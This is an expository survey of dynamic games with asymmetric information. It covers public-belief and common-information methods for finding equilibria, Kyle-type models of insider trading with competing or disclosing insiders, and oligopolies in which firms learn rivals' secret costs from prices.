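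## Private types and public actions: beliefs that everyone can compute

Aumann and Maschler's negotiator is the only player with private information. When every player has a private type, each has to interpret the others' actions while deciding how much its own actions will reveal. This stays manageable if everyone sees all the actions and the types are independent. A player's own type is then no evidence about anyone else's, so all observers of a given player hold the same belief about its type. That belief is public, and the player it concerns can compute it too, so nobody has to guess what the others believe.

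### From strategies to rules

Control engineers developed the common-information method for teams. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to players with different aims. The method first divides each player's information into a common part, which everyone has, and a private part. If all actions are public and each player sees only its own type, the common part is the record of past actions and the private part is the player's type.

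A strategy normally specifies an action for every combination of record and type. The method splits this into two steps. The record first determines a rule, written γ, which assigns each possible type an action or a probability distribution over actions. The player then applies the rule to its actual type. In equilibrium everyone knows the strategies as well as the record, so everyone knows which rule each player is using, but only the player itself knows its type. It is as if each player had a representative who sees only the record and chooses the rule. The representatives play a game in which they all have the same information, but each has to choose a whole rule instead of a single action.

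The record grows every round. The players therefore summarise it in a public belief π, the probability distribution of the state and everyone's private information given the record. Bayes' rule supplies the next belief:

π(t+1) = F(π(t), γ₁(t), γ₂(t), new public information)

Every player knows every term on the right-hand side. The game can then be solved backward. For each public belief possible at the last date, one solves a one-shot game by finding rules that are best replies to each other, and records what each type expects to earn. One then adds these values to the payoffs of the previous date and repeats the process. During play, each player computes the current public belief, looks up the rule for it and applies that rule to their own type.

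The update depends on the rules γ because the same action can be strong evidence under one rule and no evidence under another. Suppose a player's type is high or low with equal probability, and the other players watch for a particular action.

| Probability of acting: high type / low type | Belief in the high type after the action | Belief after no action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.5 | Bayes' rule does not apply |
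| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players' strategies depend only on the public belief and their own current private information, not on the rest of the history. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016) apply this idea to games with no final date in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*. It suits these games because the public belief has the same number of dimensions however long the game has lasted.

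### When past rules do not matter

If chance instead draws a new type every period, independently of the last, the observers in the table still learn about the old type, but their belief about the next one is 0.5 in every row. The public belief may still respond to public events, but F no longer depends on the rules γ. Nayyar and colleagues call this property strategy independence of beliefs.

Several kinds of game have the property. In one, the players share all their observations and actions one period late. Nobody needs to infer yesterday's observation from yesterday's action, because the observation is now public. With a longer delay the property generally fails, since actions then give evidence about observations that are still private. The property still holds with a longer delay if the player with the private observations has no influence on the state and nobody sees that player's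 actions.

Ordinary backward induction works in these games. It requires solving only a one-shot game at each date, and no player has to consider how its choice of rule will change what the others believe later. Nayyar and colleagues compare this to one-way separation, in which control depends on estimation but not the reverse.

*Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to games with linear dynamics and normal noise. If the costs are quadratic and meet certain conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind, even when nonlinear rules are allowed, and it can be found by solving a sequence of linear equations. Staircase rules like those in Witsenhausen's problem do not appear in this equilibrium, presumably because there is nothing to signal.

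Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, explain that signalling depends on whose later payoffs the private information will affect. If it will affect nobody's, there is no signalling. If it will affect only those of the player who has it, the others still study that player's actions to predict what it will do next. If it will affect only the others' payoffs, as in cheap talk, the player signals only when revealing something improves its own future payoff. Members of a team often have reason to signal, as in Witsenhausen's problem.

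### When rules and beliefs depend on each other

Types usually last for more than one period. If a type stays the same with probability 0.9, the belief of 0.8 in the middle row of the table becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in the next period. Under the rule in the top row, the belief would still be 0.5. The value of an action therefore depends on the rule for the current period, which the player is trying to find.

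Ouyang and colleagues, like Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, deal with this by solving for a fixed point at every date and every public belief. With costs instead of payoffs, player 1's equilibrium rule γ₁* must choose, for each type x₁, the action u₁ that minimises

E[ current cost + V₁( F(π, γ₁*, γ₂*, u₁, u₂), x₁′ ) ]

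where V₁ is player 1's expected future cost and x₁′ is its next type. The rule γ₁* is both the solution and an ingredient of F. When player 1 considers a different action, u₁ changes inside F but γ₁* does not, because the others will go on interpreting its actions by the rule they expect. This is where the signalling incentive enters the equation.

Suppose an optional action costs the high type 1 and the low type 3, and that each type's later payoff is 4 times the probability the others then assign to the high type. Both types are equally likely at first. If the others expect only the high type to act, acting raises their belief from 0 to 1. This gain of 4 exceeds the low type's cost, so the low type would act too, and the expected rule is not a fixed point. The rule is a fixed point if the high type always acts and the low type acts with probability 1/3. Acting then raises the belief from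 0 to only 3/4, which is worth 3, so the low type is indifferent. The high type still gains 2 by acting.

In another fixed point, neither type acts. This depends on what the others would believe after an unexpected action, which Bayes' rule does not determine. Vasal and Anastasopoulos assume that observers learn nothing from such an action and update their belief only for the usual changes in the type. The belief then stays at 1/2, so neither type has a reason to act. If the others instead took the action as proof of a high type, the high type would act and this equilibrium would disappear.

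### Linear rules that reveal part of a type

Vasal and Anastasopoulos apply the method to a two-player linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) game. Each player's type is a list of numbers that follows its own linear equation with normal shocks. Each player sees their own type exactly and both players' actions, which may also affect the types.

Suppose player 1 uses the linear rule u₁ = K₁·x₁ + m₁, and the public belief about x₁ is normal with mean x̂₁ and covariance Σ₁. Observers can treat the action as a measurement of the type and use the Kalman filter, so the belief stays normal. With A₁ for the matrix that carries the type forward and Q₁ for the covariance of the shocks, the covariance follows

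Σ₁(t+1) = A₁·(I − G₁K₁)·Σ₁·(I − G₁K₁)ᵀ·A₁ᵀ + Q₁

where G₁ = Σ₁K₁ᵀ(K₁Σ₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ determines how far the estimate moves in response to the action. Unlike in the one-controller problem, the gain K₁ appears in the covariance equation, so by choosing how to act, player 1 also chooses how much the other player will learn.

If the type is a single number, any gain other than zero reveals it completely, because observers can subtract m₁ and divide by K₁. A linear rule can hide part of a type only if the type has several components. In one of Vasal and Anastasopoulos's examples, the type has two components. Each keeps 90 per cent of its value from period to period and receives a shock of variance 1. The action is a single number, and the player gives both components the same weight, −1.062, so observers learn their sum every period but nothing about their difference. The variance of the observers' belief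 about each component settles at 3.132, compared with 1 if the player revealed everything and about 5.26 if the player revealed nothing.

A player may also hide something that it could reveal. In a second example, each player's action consists of two numbers, enough to reveal both components. Player 1, whose components persist at rates of 0.9 and 0.8, reveals both. Player 2, whose components both persist at 0.9, reveals only their sum. These are steady states, which would arise in an infinite-horizon game, and Vasal and Anastasopoulos assume without proof that their method extends to that game.

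For a game with a last date, the algorithm runs backward and then forward. The backward pass finds the gains for every possible pair of covariances. Future costs depend on the next covariances, which depend on the current gains, so each pair requires solving an equation with the gains on both sides. The forward pass starts from the known initial covariances and, at each date, looks up the gains and uses them to compute the next covariances. Players can compute the means only as they observe the actions. Each player's rule is linear in its own type and in the public estimates of both types. When one player's rule is linear, the other faces a quadratic problem, so no nonlinear rule would do better.

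The algorithm works only if the equation for the gains has a solution. Positive definite costs give each player a single best reply but do not guarantee that a consistent pair of gains exists, and Vasal and Anastasopoulos have no general proof that one does. When actions are single numbers, they derive a quadratic equation for the size of the gain and give a condition under which it has a real solution.

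### Several views of one hidden variable

When players have separate noisy readings of the same thing, their types are no longer independent. Each player's reading helps it predict the others' readings, so its belief about their beliefs is private too, and the infinite regress seems to return.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, show that it stops at the second step if everyone sees the actions and the readings are independent once the hidden variable v is given. For each possible value of v, everyone can compute how likely player 2 is to hold any particular belief ξ₂. These probabilities π₂(ξ₂ | v) form a public table. Player 1 does not know which row of the table applies, so it averages the rows, using its own belief ξ₁ about v as weights:

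P(player 2 holds ξ₂) = Σ over v of π₂(ξ₂ | v)·ξ₁(v)

Player 1 needs only its own belief and the public table, and the same calculation gives the beliefs of every higher order. These beliefs differ from one another, but the players don't have to store them separately.

The journal version, *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2025), gives the example of a network that is either secure or insecure. A legitimate user and an attacker each decide every period whether to send a request. Players who send a request get a reading of the network's status that is right 90 per cent of the time, so sending a request is partly a way to learn whether the network is secure. Players who don't send one get a reading that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

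Suppose the odds start even and each player receives one reading of the more accurate kind. A player who reads "secure" assigns probability 0.9 to the network being secure. If it is secure, the other player has a 0.9 chance of holding the same belief, 0.9, and a 0.1 chance of holding the belief 0.1. If it is insecure, these chances are reversed. The first player therefore gives the other a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of holding the belief 0.9, and expects the other's belief to be 0.756 on average.

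Actions change both the private beliefs and the table. If player 2 sends requests only after reading "secure", a request raises player 1's belief from 0.1 to 0.5. If player 2 sends requests regardless of what it reads, player 1 learns nothing from them.

In the LQG version, v is a normal variable that never changes, and the rules are linear in each player's own estimate. Given v, the average of player 2's estimate is E·v + f, where E and f are public. Player 1 therefore expects player 2's estimate to be E times its own, plus f. In the earlier one-shot example with two readings, E was 1/2 and f was 0. The players can compute E and the covariances before play begins, but f depends on the actions they take. The backward calculation must therefore allow for every value of f, which the standard LQG problem does not require.

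### How much signalling changes behaviour

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos compute an example that shows how strong the signalling incentive is. Two agents work on a project with an unknown attribute v, which has variance 1. Agent 1 chooses an effort a₁ and earns a₁v + ½a₁a₂ − a₁², and agent 2's payoff has the same form. Each does best when its effort suits the project, and each benefits from the other's effort. If both see v exactly, each chooses an effort of 2/3 of v in every period.

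When readings are noisy, each agent multiplies its own estimate by a gain and, once there is a public record, adds a term based on that record. The table compares the first-period gains found for a two-period game with the gains that the same payoffs would imply if the game ended after one period.

| What the agents see | First-period gain, one-period game | First-period gain, two-period game |
|---|---|---|
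| Both see v exactly | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Both see v with noise of variance 1 | 0.571 | 0.672 |
| Agent 1 sees v exactly, agent 2 with noise of variance 2: agent 1 | 0.553 | 0.713 |
| The same game: agent 2 | 0.638 | 0.678 |

In the second row, signalling raises the gain by about 0.10. An agent that works harder in the first period leads its partner to infer a higher v and work harder in the second. The partner is not misled in equilibrium, because it knows the gain and divides by it, but an agent that used the lower gain would make its partner underestimate v. When only agent 1 sees v exactly, its gain rises by 0.16. Agent 2's gain rises less, and only in response to agent 1's extra effort, because agent 2 has no information about v that agent 1 lacks.

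In the second period of the game with equal noise, the gain falls to 0.533. There is no later period to influence, and each agent has already learned its partner's first estimate from the partner's effort. In a ten-period game, the gains fall toward 0.5 as the agents rely more on the public record and less on their private estimates to predict each other.

A single decision-maker who chose both efforts would do better, and its advantage grows with the number of periods. As it learned v, its total reward per period would approach 1. Part of the difference would remain even if both agents saw v exactly. They would earn only 8/9 between them, because neither takes into account what its effort is worth to the other.

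### Correcting an estimate after seeing the opponent's action

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, model a game in which a hidden state changes over time and both players' actions affect it. One motivating example is a government and a mining company bidding over extraction rights whose value changes. Each player has private noisy readings of the state and sees the other's past actions. Each sets its action by multiplying its own estimate of the state by a gain, and each knows the other's gain.

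Before using its latest reading, player 1 goes back to its previous estimate z₁ and corrects it for what player 2 has just done:

corrected z₁ = z₁ + J₁·(u₂ − K₂·z₁)

The bracket compares player 2's action with the one player 2 would have taken if it had held player 1's estimate. The factor J₁ depends on how accurate the two estimates are and how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose the state is a single number, and the players estimate it as 1 and 3, with independent errors of equal variance. Both players then correct their estimates to 2, which halves the error variance. Whenever the actions fully reveal the estimates, the players reach the same corrected estimate, which they carry forward and combine with their new private readings.

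Hambly and colleagues show that an earlier paper on the zero-sum version omitted this correction and used the one-controller filter. The resulting estimates violate the law of iterated expectations, which backward induction uses at every step, so the earlier paper's solution fails.

With the correction in place, Hambly and colleagues derive an equilibrium in which each player uses the same gains as if both saw the state, but applies them to an estimate of it. This is close to certainty equivalence and very different from the project example, where the gains depend on the noise. The difference comes partly from restricting players to linear rules whose gains the opponent knows, so neither player can mislead the other by departing from the expected gain. They acknowledge that with a wider class of rules, players can mislead each other and an equilibrium may not exist.

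Another step in the argument looks doubtful. At every date, Hambly and colleagues set player 1's expectation of player 2's estimate equal to player 1's own estimate. This is correct at the start, because the players in their set-up have no common prior. But once the actions have given the players a common corrected estimate, each player moves only part of the way from it towards a new reading. Player 1 should then expect player 2's new estimate to lie between the common estimate and player 1's own new estimate, as in Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos's formula. The proof that the gains are unchanged uses Hambly and colleagues' simpler expectation, so that result may not hold beyond the first date.

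### Equilibria that may not exist and equilibria left out

The most serious objection to structured equilibria is that a game may not have one. Ouyang and colleagues prove existence only for a subclass of their games. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) presents a general proof for compact sets of types and actions. But in 2022 Tang and colleagues published a counterexample, also with independent types, that disproves the general theorem if it is correct. The 2025 version of *Structured Equilibria* cites this counterexample and describes the general question as unresolved.

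Existence could fail because a structured strategy must prescribe the same play after any two histories that lead to the same public belief. A player who randomises between actions must be indifferent between them, and sometimes this may be possible only if later play depends on which action the player took, even though the actions lead to the same belief. The weak point of the 2020 proof may be that it takes the limit of equilibria in slightly perturbed games. Two histories can have slightly different beliefs and different continuations in every perturbed game, yet have identical beliefs in the limit.

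The fixed-point equations can still be solved numerically for specific games, as Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos do. Any solution is an equilibrium whether or not a general theorem exists.

The method also misses some equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma nobody has a private type, so the public belief never changes and a structured strategy cannot punish a player for an earlier defection. The method therefore excludes the cooperation that threats of punishment can sustain when the game repeats forever. Ouyang and colleagues regard such punishments as coordination rather than signalling, because the players base their actions on past events that no longer affect payoffs. Gupta and colleagues give a linear-Gaussian game with other Nash equilibria that their algorithm cannot find.

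*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015) sets out the general method. It defends restricting attention to structured strategies by analogy with games of symmetric information, where economists often concentrate on equilibria that depend only on the current state because the strategies are simpler. A structured equilibrium also withstands deviations that use the full history, because a player cannot gain by using a more complicated strategy when everyone else uses a structured one.

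## Insider traders who learn from each other's orders

The common-information method works best when every player sees every action, but stock-market traders usually see only a price, which reflects the combined orders of informed and uninformed traders. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) presents the standard model of such a market, in which a single trader knows what an asset will be worth and tries to profit from this knowledge without revealing it.

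### One round of trading

The asset's value v is normal with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀. The insider knows v and submits an order x, positive to buy and negative to sell. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the value, submit a random total u with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A market maker sees only the sum x + u and takes the other side at a price equal to the expected value of v given that sum. Competition between market makers keeps the price at this level, so they break even on average.

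Suppose each share in the total order moves the price by λ, so that p = p₀ + λ·(x + u). The noise averages zero, so the insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)·x. The best order is (v − p₀)/(2λ), which means that the insider trades β = 1/(2λ) shares per dollar of mispricing. To the market maker, the total order is then a noisy measurement of v, and the usual regression formula gives

λ = βΣ₀/(β²Σ₀ + σ²)

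Substituting β = 1/(2λ) gives β²Σ₀ = σ². The insider's order therefore has the same variance as the noise trading, and

β = σ/√Σ₀ and λ = √Σ₀/(2σ)

With a prior variance of 4 and a noise standard deviation of σ = 100, the insider trades 50 shares per dollar of mispricing, and each share moves the price by λ = 0.01. If the asset is worth 3 dollars more than p₀, the insider buys 150 shares, expects to push the price up by 1.50, and expects to earn 225. Averaged over all values of v, the insider's profit is 100, which the noise traders lose. Half the variance of the total order comes from information, so observing the price halves the variance of v, from 4 to 2. If σ doubled, the insider would double its orders, λ would halve, the profit would double, and the price would be just as informative.

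The first agent in Witsenhausen's problem incurs a cost to be understood. Kyle's insider wants to avoid being understood, because it profits only from what the market maker fails to infer. Still, promising to trade less would not raise its expected profit, even if the market maker believed the promise. The price impact would fall, but the insider's expected profit would be βΣ₀σ²/(β²Σ₀ + σ²), which is largest at the β it already uses.

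### Holding back

When trading lasts several rounds, the insider must also consider how each order will affect later prices. Suppose there are two rounds, each with half the variance of the noise trading. By Kyle's equations, the insider trades 23.6 shares per dollar of mispricing in the first round, compared with 35.4 if the market closed after that round. The insider trades less because of the signalling incentive, which here is an incentive to conceal. The remaining variance is 2.77 after the first round and 1.38 after the second, and the insider's total profit rises from 100 to 124.

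As the rounds become more frequent, the solution approaches a simple limit. With time running from 0 to 1,

λ = √Σ₀/σ, Σ(t) = (1 − t)·Σ₀ and β(t) = σ/(√Σ₀·(1 − t))

where Σ(t) is the variance that remains at time t. In the example, the price impact stays at 0.02, the price reveals the value at a steady rate until nothing is left, and the profit is 200, twice that of a single round.

The price impact has to be constant. If it were going to fall, the insider could buy heavily, push the price up, and later sell at a higher average price than it paid, making unlimited profit by doing this on a larger and larger scale. If the price impact were going to rise, the insider would use all its information beforehand. Later orders would then contain no information, and the market maker would stop responding to them, which contradicts the assumed rise. The level of the price impact depends on the total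 information the price must incorporate. Noise trading causes almost all the price movement from moment to moment, so λ²σ² must add up to Σ₀ over the day.

The insider trades much less than the noise traders, but its orders keep pushing the price in the same direction, so they determine the final price. If price impact is constant, the insider doesn't care when it trades, as long as the price reaches v by the end. But the market maker's prices are correct only if the insider trades at a steady pace.

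Beliefs about beliefs are simple to handle in this model because the price is the mean of the public belief, which the insider can compute as easily as the market maker can. Kyle proved that exactly one equilibrium has linear rules. He suspected that the game with many rounds has no nonlinear equilibria, but he could not prove it.

### Rivals who know the same thing

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave several insiders the same information. This changes little if there is only one round of trading. With the numbers above, two insiders who both know v make a combined profit of 94, compared with 100 for a single insider, and the variance of v remaining after trading is 1.33 instead of 2.

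When trading lasts many rounds, a lone insider can hold back and profit later, but if two insiders compete, one who holds back leaves the profit to the other. Both therefore trade early, and most of their information reaches the price very quickly. In the limit, as the interval between rounds shrinks to zero, the price reveals all of their information immediately.

### Rivals who know different things

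Insiders with identical information have nothing to learn from each other. *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1996) gave each trader a different signal. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (Choi and Larsen, 2026) uses a version in which each of M traders observes its own signal aᵢ, and the asset is worth the sum of all the signals. The signals all have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation.

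With two traders, trader 1 has to forecast a₂ to estimate what the asset is worth. It also has to forecast trader 2's orders, because they will move the price, and those orders depend on trader 2's estimate of a₁. Trader 2 learns about a₁ from a price that trader 1's own orders have influenced, so an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs seems unavoidable.

Foster and Viswanathan avoid it through symmetry and the public price (the section on firms with secret costs gives the general argument). The market maker has no reason to distinguish between the traders, so it has the same estimate of each trader's signal, t = p/M. In equilibrium, each trader orders β·(aᵢ − t) shares, where β changes from round to round. Trader 2's order then depends only on its own signal and a number that everyone knows.

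Let ρ be the correlation between the two signals given the prices so far. Anyone can compute ρ in advance. Trader 1 expects a₂ − t to be ρ·(a₁ − t), so it estimates the mispricing at (1 + ρ)·(a₁ − t). It expects trader 2's estimate of the mispricing to be ρ times its own. At the next level, it expects trader 2 to expect trader 1's estimate to be ρ² times its actual value. Trader 1's whole hierarchy of expectations follows from its signal, the price and ρ.

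Checking that this is an equilibrium also requires knowing what trader 1 would do after departing from its usual rule. The public estimate t would then be wrong in a way that only trader 1 knew. If t̂ is what the estimate would have been without the departure, trader 1's best order becomes β·(a₁ − t) + α·(t̂ − t), where α is another constant for the round, so t̂ is the only extra number it needs to remember.

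### From a race to a wait

The market learns about the sum a₁ + a₂ from the price, but not about the difference between the signals. The better the market knows the sum, the more a high a₁ implies a low a₂, so the correlation ρ falls as trading goes on. With two traders, ρ approaches −1 even if the signals were positively correlated at the start.

While ρ is positive, each trader expects the other to trade in the same direction and wants to trade before the other moves the price. Once ρ is negative, each expects the other to trade in the wrong direction. Li (2026), in *Continuous-time trading with multiple insiders and price impact*, explains that traders then postpone their orders because they expect a better price after their rivals trade.

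Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the continuous-time version. They found an explicit linear equilibrium, the only one, whenever the signals are imperfectly correlated. They also confirmed Holden and Subrahmanyam's conjecture that no linear equilibrium exists when the signals are identical. For two traders, Cao, Ma and Ye (2015), in *Disclosure, Learning, and Coordination*, give a closed form that can be written as

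Σ(t) = Σ₀/(1 − r·ln(1 − t)), with r = (1 + ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀)

where ρ₀ is the initial correlation. The table applies this formula to the running example. The lone insider in the first row knows v, and so has the information of both traders combined.

| Who is informed | Variance left at t = 0.1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 0.99 | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1.0% | 200 |
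| Two, correlation 0 | 90% | 59% | 30% | 18% | 185 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 76% | 32% | 13% | 6.7% | 187 |
| Two, correlation 0.9 | 33% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 145 |

Competition speeds up the early learning only if the insiders' signals start out positively correlated. Even in that case, Back and colleagues prove that after some date the price is less informative than it would be with a lone insider. That date comes 85 per cent of the way through trading if the initial correlation is 0.5, and almost 99 per cent of the way through if it is 0.9. If the signals start out uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the price is less informative from the beginning.

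The race also ends well before trading does. With an initial correlation of 0.5, ρ reaches zero just before halfway through the trading period. Unless the signals are identical at first, the formula implies that ρ reaches zero before 63 per cent of the period has passed.

With a correlation of 0.5, the price impact starts at 0.035 and falls to 0.013 about four-fifths of the way through. It then rises without limit because the market maker is wary of the information left over at the end, and the market becomes almost completely illiquid. Cao (1995), in *Imperfect Competition in Securities Markets with Diversely Informed Traders*, had already found this pattern and showed that the model approaches Holden and Subrahmanyam's immediate revelation as the correlation goes to 1.

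Choi and Larsen prove that Foster and Viswanathan's original model, with separate trading rounds, has an equilibrium, which had gone unproved for thirty years. They also prove that this equilibrium approaches Back and colleagues' solution as the rounds become more frequent. They guess the variance left after the last round, work backward to the start, and adjust the guess until the initial variance is right. This works because symmetry reduces the equilibrium to a recursion in a single variable.

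Traders have more to keep track of when their information is not symmetric. *Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1994) studies two traders, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. The less informed trader can still learn about the extra information from the order flow, and learns more from it than the market maker does. According to Li's summary, the better-informed trader therefore begins by trading mainly on the signal that both have, and uses the extra information later, when the rival has little time left to learn from these orders. Choi and Larsen's proof does not cover this case.

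### Does risk aversion stop the race?

The traders discussed so far care only about expected profit. A risk-averse insider also worries about the prices it will get on later orders, since noise trading could move them either way. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* that such insiders trade on their information quickly, with or without rivals.

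Li extends this to continuous time and reports a linear equilibrium even when several insiders know v exactly. They trade like one insider whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. A more risk-tolerant insider trades more slowly, so the price approaches v more slowly when there are more insiders. In the running example, a lone insider with a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar leaves a variance of 0.59 at half-time, while two such insiders leave 1.11. Li also finds that if the second insider arrives late, the first trades faster before the arrival and more slowly afterwards.

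The step that reduces the insiders to a single trader looks doubtful. It works if their orders always rise and fall in proportion, but in a Nash equilibrium each insider can change its own rule while the others' rules stay fixed. For two insiders, this adds twice the rival's trading intensity to the equation for how quickly market depth grows. With that term included, two equally risk-averse insiders who follow linear rules can't bring the price all the way to v by the end, so the equilibrium seems to disappear again. The step is also doubtful because, as risk aversion goes to zero, Li's formulas approach Kyle's solution for a lone insider, however many insiders there are, whereas Back and colleagues showed that risk-neutral insiders with identical signals have no linear equilibrium. Li's solution may describe insiders who coordinate and share risk better than it describes insiders who compete.

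### When insiders must report their trades

Many countries require company insiders to report their trades. If they must report immediately after each round, Kyle's strategy no longer works. The market maker could divide the reported order by β and learn v exactly. Later orders would then have no effect on the price, so an insider who first sent a misleading order could profit without limit.

Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, found an equilibrium in which the insider avoids this by adding a random amount to its order. With two rounds of trading and the same numbers as before, the insider buys 25 shares per dollar of mispricing in the first round, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of 50 shares. If the asset is worth one dollar more than its price, the insider still sells about 31 per cent of the time.

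An insider will randomise like this only if every order yields the same expected profit. Suppose the mispricing is m and the first order is x. The insider then earns (m − 0.01x)·x on average in the first round. The report moves the starting price for the second round by 0.02x, so that round is worth 25·(m − 0.02x)². The two amounts add up to 25m² for every x. An order in the wrong direction loses money in the first round but leaves a larger mispricing to exploit in the second.

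The insider's expected profit over the two rounds is 100, compared with 124 when it does not have to report. With reporting, adding rounds does not raise the profit, so when trading is very frequent, disclosure halves it from 200 to 100. The price also reflects the insider's information sooner. The remaining variance is 2 instead of 2.77 after the first report, and zero after the last.

Cao and colleagues apply the same disclosure rule to two insiders with different signals. Each insider knows the random part of their own orders, so they learn from the reports twice as fast as the market maker does. If the signals start out uncorrelated, they stay uncorrelated, and the insiders together trade like a single insider who knows both signals. The insiders no longer go through a late phase of waiting, and the price is more informative at every date than without disclosure.

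Disclosure usually lowers the two insiders' profits. With uncorrelated signals, their combined profit in the example falls from 185 to 100. It can rise if each signal is nearly uninformative on its own, because disclosure then helps the insiders combine their information. Cao and colleagues' formulas imply that each signal would have to explain less than about 2.3 per cent of the variance in the asset's value. With three or more insiders, disclosure always lowers their profits.

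### Information that keeps arriving

In all these models the insiders receive their information once, before trading starts, and their advantage ends on a fixed date. *Speculative Dynamics* (Bernhardt, Seiler and Taub, 2009) is about large investors who keep getting new information. Each period, the asset's value is a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a new shock from each of several sources. Each speculator observes one source. Everyone also sees past prices and the current price before their orders go through.

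Here the regress of beliefs about beliefs can no longer be truncated. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a trading rule as a sum of terms, each of which gives past signals a weight that fades at a constant rate. If the rivals' rules have k such terms, the best reply has k + 1, because a speculator has to track what its rivals track and something more. The equilibrium rule therefore has infinitely many terms. They prove that such an equilibrium exists by showing that repeated rounds of best replies converge. The proof works because the situation is statistically the same in every period, so a rule that is best on average is also best at each date.

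Parts of the equilibrium are still simple. Each speculator orders the amount it would trade on its private signals, minus the market maker's forecast of that amount. Although the order flow is complicated, the price the market maker sets from it follows the same kind of one-term process as the value itself.

Speculators trade so much harder on new signals than on old ones that most of their profit comes from the latest two or three signals. Past prices lose importance even faster, and only the most recent one has much effect. The exact rule needs infinitely many terms, but an approximation with a few might therefore lose little.

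Unless the signals are highly correlated, more competition makes the market maker's estimates of recent shocks more accurate and its estimates of older ones less accurate. The second effect is larger, so the total error rises. The speculators' combined profit hardly changes. These results come from numerical comparisons that assume new information arrives exactly as often as the market opens. Large investors can usually trade many times between one piece of news and the next, which would give them more time to race each other and to wait.

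## Firms with secret costs that watch one market price

Unlike an insider trader, who profits from what the market has not yet inferred, a manufacturer with low costs benefits when its rivals learn about them, because they expect it to produce a lot and so produce less themselves. Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2017), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, study a new market in which every firm wants its rivals to believe its costs are low, while also trying to learn their costs from a price that everyone sees.

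### The market

Each of n firms has a constant cost per unit, Cᵢ, which chance draws once from a normal distribution with mean π₀ and variance g₀. A firm knows only its own cost. From time 0 to time T it continuously chooses an output Qᵢ, which no other firm sees. What all of them see is a process Y, whose change over a short time dt is

dY = (p̄ − Q₁ − … − Qₙ)·dt + σ·dZ

In effect, dY/dt is the market price. It equals p̄ minus total output, plus random demand shocks of size σ. Each firm earns the price minus its cost on every unit and discounts future profits at rate r.

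A linear strategy has the form

Qᵢ(t) = α(t)·Cᵢ + (a weighted sum of past price changes) + δ(t)

Bonatti and colleagues look for equilibria in which all firms use the same weights and in which past prices matter only through what they imply about costs. A firm may deviate to any other strategy, including a nonlinear one.

### Why the regress stops

A firm estimates its rivals' costs from the market price, allowing for the effect of its own past output. No other firm saw that output, so the estimate is private. If the firm acts on its estimate, its rivals have to estimate that estimate, which seems to lead to an infinite regress.

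The case of two firms shows why it does not. Both firms use the same known rule, so anyone can work out how much of their output depends on past prices and remove its effect from the price. This leaves the total cost C₁ + C₂, multiplied by −α, plus noise. The whole price history therefore amounts to a single noisy reading of total cost. An outsider who knows the strategies but sees only prices would use this reading to form the public belief Π, the expected average cost. Firm 1 can subtract its own cost from the same reading to get a noisy reading of C₂. Anyone can recover the reading of total cost from Π, so firm 1's estimate of C₂ depends only on Π and C₁.

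For n firms, firm i's estimate of its rivals' average cost is

Mᵢ = z·Π + (1 − z)·Cᵢ, with z = n²g₀/(n(n − 1)g₀ + γ)

where γ is the variance of total cost given past prices. At the start z is 1 and every firm shares the public belief. As prices reveal more, z rises toward n/(n − 1), and the weight on the firm's own cost becomes negative. For a given average, a higher cost of its own means that its rivals' costs are lower.

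Suppose two firms' costs each have mean 10 and variance 1, and the price history amounts to a reading of 24 for total cost, with error variance 2. The outsider's estimate of total cost moves halfway from 20 to 24, so Π is half of 22, or 11. If firm 1's cost is 8, it subtracts 8 from 24 to get a reading of 16 for its rival's cost. Its estimate of that cost moves a third of the way from 10 to 16, which gives 12. The formula gives the same answer, with z equal to 4/3.

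Firm 2 estimates C₁ by the same formula, and the only number in it that firm 1 does not know is C₂. Firm 1 puts in its own estimate, 12, and expects firm 2's estimate to be 10.67. The next levels are 11.11 and 10.96, and the sequence approaches the public belief of 11. No level requires any further information, so each firm's strategy reduces to

Qᵢ = α·Cᵢ + β·Π + δ

Foster and Viswanathan used this argument for insider traders, and Bonatti and colleagues extended it to every symmetric linear strategy. Like the traders, a firm that departs from its usual rule must keep track of one more number.

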